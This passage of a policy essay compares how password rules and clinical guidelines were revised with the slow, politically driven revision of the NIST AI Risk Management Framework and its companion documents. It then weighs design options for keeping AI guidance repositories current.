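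Websites can change their rules. Alroomi and Li cite an earlier survey of 69 sites, 45% of which changed their password policy between 2007 and 2009. More sites had length and complexity rules by the end of that period, so the old advice was still spreading only a few years before researchers discredited it.

A site that changes its password rule must also decide what to do about existing passwords. If it lets users keep them, the new rule protects only new accounts, and if it makes everyone choose a new one, users complain. Similarly, AI developers who replaced a weak safety test would have to retest models already in use or accept that those models had passed only the old test.

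### The revision of the NIST AI RMF

The password guidelines changed because researchers could measure how well the old rules worked. Thieves had published millions of stolen passwords, which showed what people really chose. Nobody has comparable evidence about the NIST AI RMF. In the 2023 text's chapter on effectiveness, NIST leaves evaluation of the framework to "future NIST activities" and encourages organisations to check for themselves whether it has helped. Without that evaluation, NIST can't easily tell which of the framework's 72 subcategories are useful and which only generate documents.

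The 2023 text promised a review by 2028, with formal input from outside experts. The White House acted first, using its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to order the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the text.

NIST wrote the original in about 18 months, from a request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. The revision has been slow by comparison. In March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead". In August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, NIST still described it as "in progress". The plan names NIST in more than 25 of its actions, so staff have had plenty of other work, and the agency may be rewriting more than the plan asked for.

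Some websites have announced a new version anyway. The title of one blog post, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), advertises an explanation of what is changing, but the text acknowledges that there is no published version 1.1. The mistake could matter to a company in a state whose law refers to the latest version of the framework.

### Political reasons for revision

The administration argued in its Action Plan that the federal government should protect free speech and keep what the administration considers ideological agendas out of AI. On this view, guidance that treats misinformation as a risk could encourage developers to suppress lawful opinions, and officials should remove it even if every test it recommends is technically sound.

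The case against the deletions is that AI has a well-documented record of hurting people through discrimination and fabricated content, and a company has to name a risk before it can test for it. The deletions could also change the practices the framework recommends. One category in its core calls for diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risks, and one subcategory calls for organisations to assess the environmental impact of their models. NIST could remove every mention of climate change but keep the environmental assessment, or read the instruction more broadly and drop both.

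A second change concerns the name of the technology. On September 29, 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in websites, reports and policy documents, though not in statutes. The White House argues that the older term no longer adequately describes what the systems can do. According to Giella, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, would reserve the new term for language models that have reached or are close to superintelligence. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI to define Super Intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one, including simple ones that are not superintelligent.

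NIST had carried out part of this order by the next day. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new name, but the framework listed there still had "AI" in its title. A text that hundreds of organisations helped to write takes much longer to change than a web page, even when the White House asks for it.

Organisations could check the reasons for the password reversal against data, and had grounds to expect that it would last. The deletions from the AI framework would look similar in a list of revisions, but a later administration could restore the deleted references as easily as this one ordered their removal. That gives companies a reason to wait before they rewrite their own policies, which adds to the users' delay.

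### Adding new texts beside the old one

NIST has kept publishing other documents while the main framework awaits revision. The July 2024 generative AI profile covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. The April 2026 concept note proposes a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The March 2026 presentation also mentions separate guidelines on automated tests, statistical models for evaluations, and monitoring AI systems after release.

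In August 2026 NIST released a draft evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon, where TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. An organisation decides what it wants to measure, then puts its AI system through test events that produce data on those points. This addresses a gap in the 2023 framework, which mostly leaves methods open. The comment period ended on October 6.

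Two more drafts followed in November. One, from NIST (2026), classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. The other, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. Both use the new federal term, "SI", while the main framework still uses "AI". Readers now have to know that the two terms mean the same thing, although a shared vocabulary was supposed to be one of the main benefits of a common framework.

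Adding documents has advantages. NIST can respond to a new problem without reopening text that took 18 months to agree on, and it can try out an idea as a draft and drop it if the comments are negative. Companies whose policies cite the main framework don't have to rewrite them each time. NIST can also give hospitals and power stations separate advice suited to each.

The burden falls mainly on small organisations, which repositories are meant to help most. Suppose a company of ten people wants to test its hiring software for bias. It could start with subcategory Measure 2.11, look up the Playbook's suggestions from 2023, check whether the generative AI profile applies, and read the draft evaluation framework. It would then have to decide which document to follow where they differ. A large company can give this job to a specialist, but a small one is likely to stop at the first document it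 finds, which may well be the oldest.

Whether adding a document is enough depends on what is wrong with the old text. The core of the AI framework states general outcomes, so a new document can usually fill in a missing method without contradicting it. NIST couldn't have fixed its password advice this way, because the new advice not to require mixed characters contradicted the old advice to require them. If the framework turns out to contain a harmful recommendation, NIST will have to withdraw it rather than just add another profile.

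### How quickly guidance goes out of date

Medicine has the best measurements of how quickly expert guidance goes out of date. Shekelle and colleagues (2001) asked experts to review 17 clinical guidelines published by a US health research agency and searched for new evidence that might change them. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about the last. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and recommended checking guidelines every three years.

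By that rule, the AI framework was due for a check in January 2026, and a review in 2028 would be about two years late. The comparison is imperfect. AI has changed much faster than most branches of medicine, which is a reason to check sooner. But advice to decide who is responsible for a risk should last longer than advice on the dose of a drug. The Playbook is more worrying than the core because its suggested actions are more specific and NIST last changed them in March 2023.

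Some parts of a guideline also go out of date sooner than others. Martínez García and colleagues (2014) followed 113 recommendations from Spanish clinical guidelines and found that about one in five was out of date after three years. Revising a whole guideline at once therefore wastes much of the effort on recommendations that are still current and delays the urgent changes.

Living guidelines are meant to let recommendations change without waiting for a new edition of the whole guideline. A standing panel watches for new evidence and changes a single recommendation when the evidence justifies it. The World Health Organization used this approach for covid-19 treatments. In November 2020 its panel advised against the antiviral drug remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022, after a trial in outpatients found that the drug reduced hospital admissions, the panel recommended it for patients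 with mild illness who were at high risk of going to hospital.

NIST could treat the Playbook the same way, since it already has separate entries for the framework's subcategories. But the covid panel had a stream of randomised trials to work from. A panel on AI testing would have far less evidence, and might change its advice whenever its members' opinions changed. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. It hasn't yet applied the same approach to its guidance on managing the risks of AI systems.

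Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Germany's federal information security office issued new password guidelines in 2019 and again in 2020. In December 2021, 14.6% of the sites in Alroomi and Li's sample met the 2019 version and 5.9% met the 2020 one. The 2020 version may have been harder to meet, but Alroomi and Li cite the short gap between versions as an example of how guideline writers can burden websites.

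### Designing repositories that can change

Kaye and Dixon, who criticised the measures listed in the OECD's catalogue, suggest that publishers of such catalogues should document, review and audit their tools and check for conflicts of interest. They also recommend a cycle from quality management in which an organisation plans a change, tries it, studies the result and acts on what it learned. They present these as starting points and don't claim to have tested them on an AI catalogue. Other repositories have tried more specific steps, and their experience gives some idea of the downsides.

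Expiry dates put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an entry. The OECD's two-year rule is one example, though it requires only that the owner update the entry. The National Guideline Clearinghouse, a US government website that collected clinical guidelines, had stricter requirements for content and accepted a guideline only if its publisher had written, revised or reviewed it within the past five years. Checking this takes permanent staff, and the site closed in July 2018 when its funding ran out. Without expiry dates, the site would have cost less to keep online, but doctors would have found more and more outdated advice in it.

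Grades of evidence let a curator keep a weak entry without implying that it is as good as the others. The World Health Organization's panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of their evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Grading requires someone to read and judge the studies, which is probably more than the OECD's small team could do for its whole catalogue. Most AI tools would also get the lowest grade. Kuehnert and colleagues found no sign of validation for most of the tools they reviewed, and a buyer might take "very low" to mean that a tool doesn't work, rather than that nobody has tested it. A label such as "no independent test found" would take less work to produce and be harder to misread.

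Withdrawal notices take almost no effort to add. When NIST finished its latest password guidelines, it put a warning on the front of the previous draft, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), with the date of withdrawal and the name and address of the replacement. Someone who finds the old draft through a search engine can see at once that it is obsolete, but people who copied the text into a company policy years ago won't see the notice. NIST could do more with notices on the AI framework. NIST's *Executive Summary*, like the web pages for other chapters, carries a general warning that an update is coming, but readers can't tell from it which subcategories are likely to change.

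A curator could learn from user reports that a method fails in practice, which download counts don't show. Security researchers already report software flaws to public lists, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as each flaw's severity. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work, and thousands of reports piled up without analysis. A catalogue of AI tools would get fewer reports, but they would be harder to check because a competitor could complain about a sound method and a user could blame a tool for their own mistake.

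Reports of failures also need a way to change the guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the agency's report on its May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The report's areas for future work include updating NIST's incident response guidelines and improving how information about incidents is shared. If NIST follows through, a failure at one company could change the advice that others receive, which rarely happens now.

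If a catalogue accepts equivalent methods, an organisation can adopt a better one before the curator has approved it. The payment card industry added such an option to its standard in 2022. A company can design its own safeguard if it shows that the safeguard achieves the stated objective, and an auditor then has to devise a way to test it. This means more paperwork for the company and more work for the auditor, so the option suits large companies with their own security experts. For a small company, it is usually cheaper to follow the listed method, even if that method is out of date.

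A company can also abuse the option by describing a weaker method as equivalent. To judge that claim, an auditor needs a clear objective to compare the method with. The card industry states an objective for each requirement. If a catalogue entry recommends a fairness ratio of 80% without explaining what kind of discrimination the ratio is supposed to detect, an auditor can't judge whether another test would work better.
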